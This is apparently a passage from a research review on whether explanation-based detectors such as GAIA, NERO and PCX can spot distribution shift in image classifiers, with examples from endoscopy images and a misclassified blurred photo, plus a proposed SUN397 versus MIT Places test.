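Shifts can be detectable even though Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps of the same image can look alike when they come from networks trained on different data. GAIA counts zeros in deep feature maps, and NERO and PCX compare hundreds of relevance values with class averages, whereas a person sees only the heatmap. GAIA-Z performed at chance level in the first block, so a clear change in deep layers can leave little trace, by that measure, close to the pixels. Rescaling for display also hides any overall fall in relevance.

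Chhetri and colleagues drew relevance maps for individual channels and found them fainter and more diffuse on images of polyps and ulcerative colitis than on images of healthy landmarks. But they had selected the four channels with the highest relevance for the healthy class, so the lower values on other images are partly a result of that selection.

A map can also look normal because the network treats the unfamiliar image as a normal one. Dreyer and colleagues describe a blurred scene photograph that an ImageNet network labelled "Windsor tie". Many training photographs of ties were low-resolution, and the network had learned to use the blur. A channel that responds to blur was therefore highly relevant, as it is for typical images of that class, and PCX did not flag the photograph. The relevance scores were probably faithful even though the label was wrong.

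The heatmaps in the 2015 experiment had the same average file size on SUN397 and MIT Places, but the gradients in deeper layers could still have differed. Running GAIA-A and PCX on the original scene classifier would show whether they did. The detectors would need to separate two sets of photographs with the same classes, a much milder shift than most of those above. If the AUROC were near 0.5 in every layer, a change in the gradients would be an unlikely cause of the poor sensitivity maps on SUN397.
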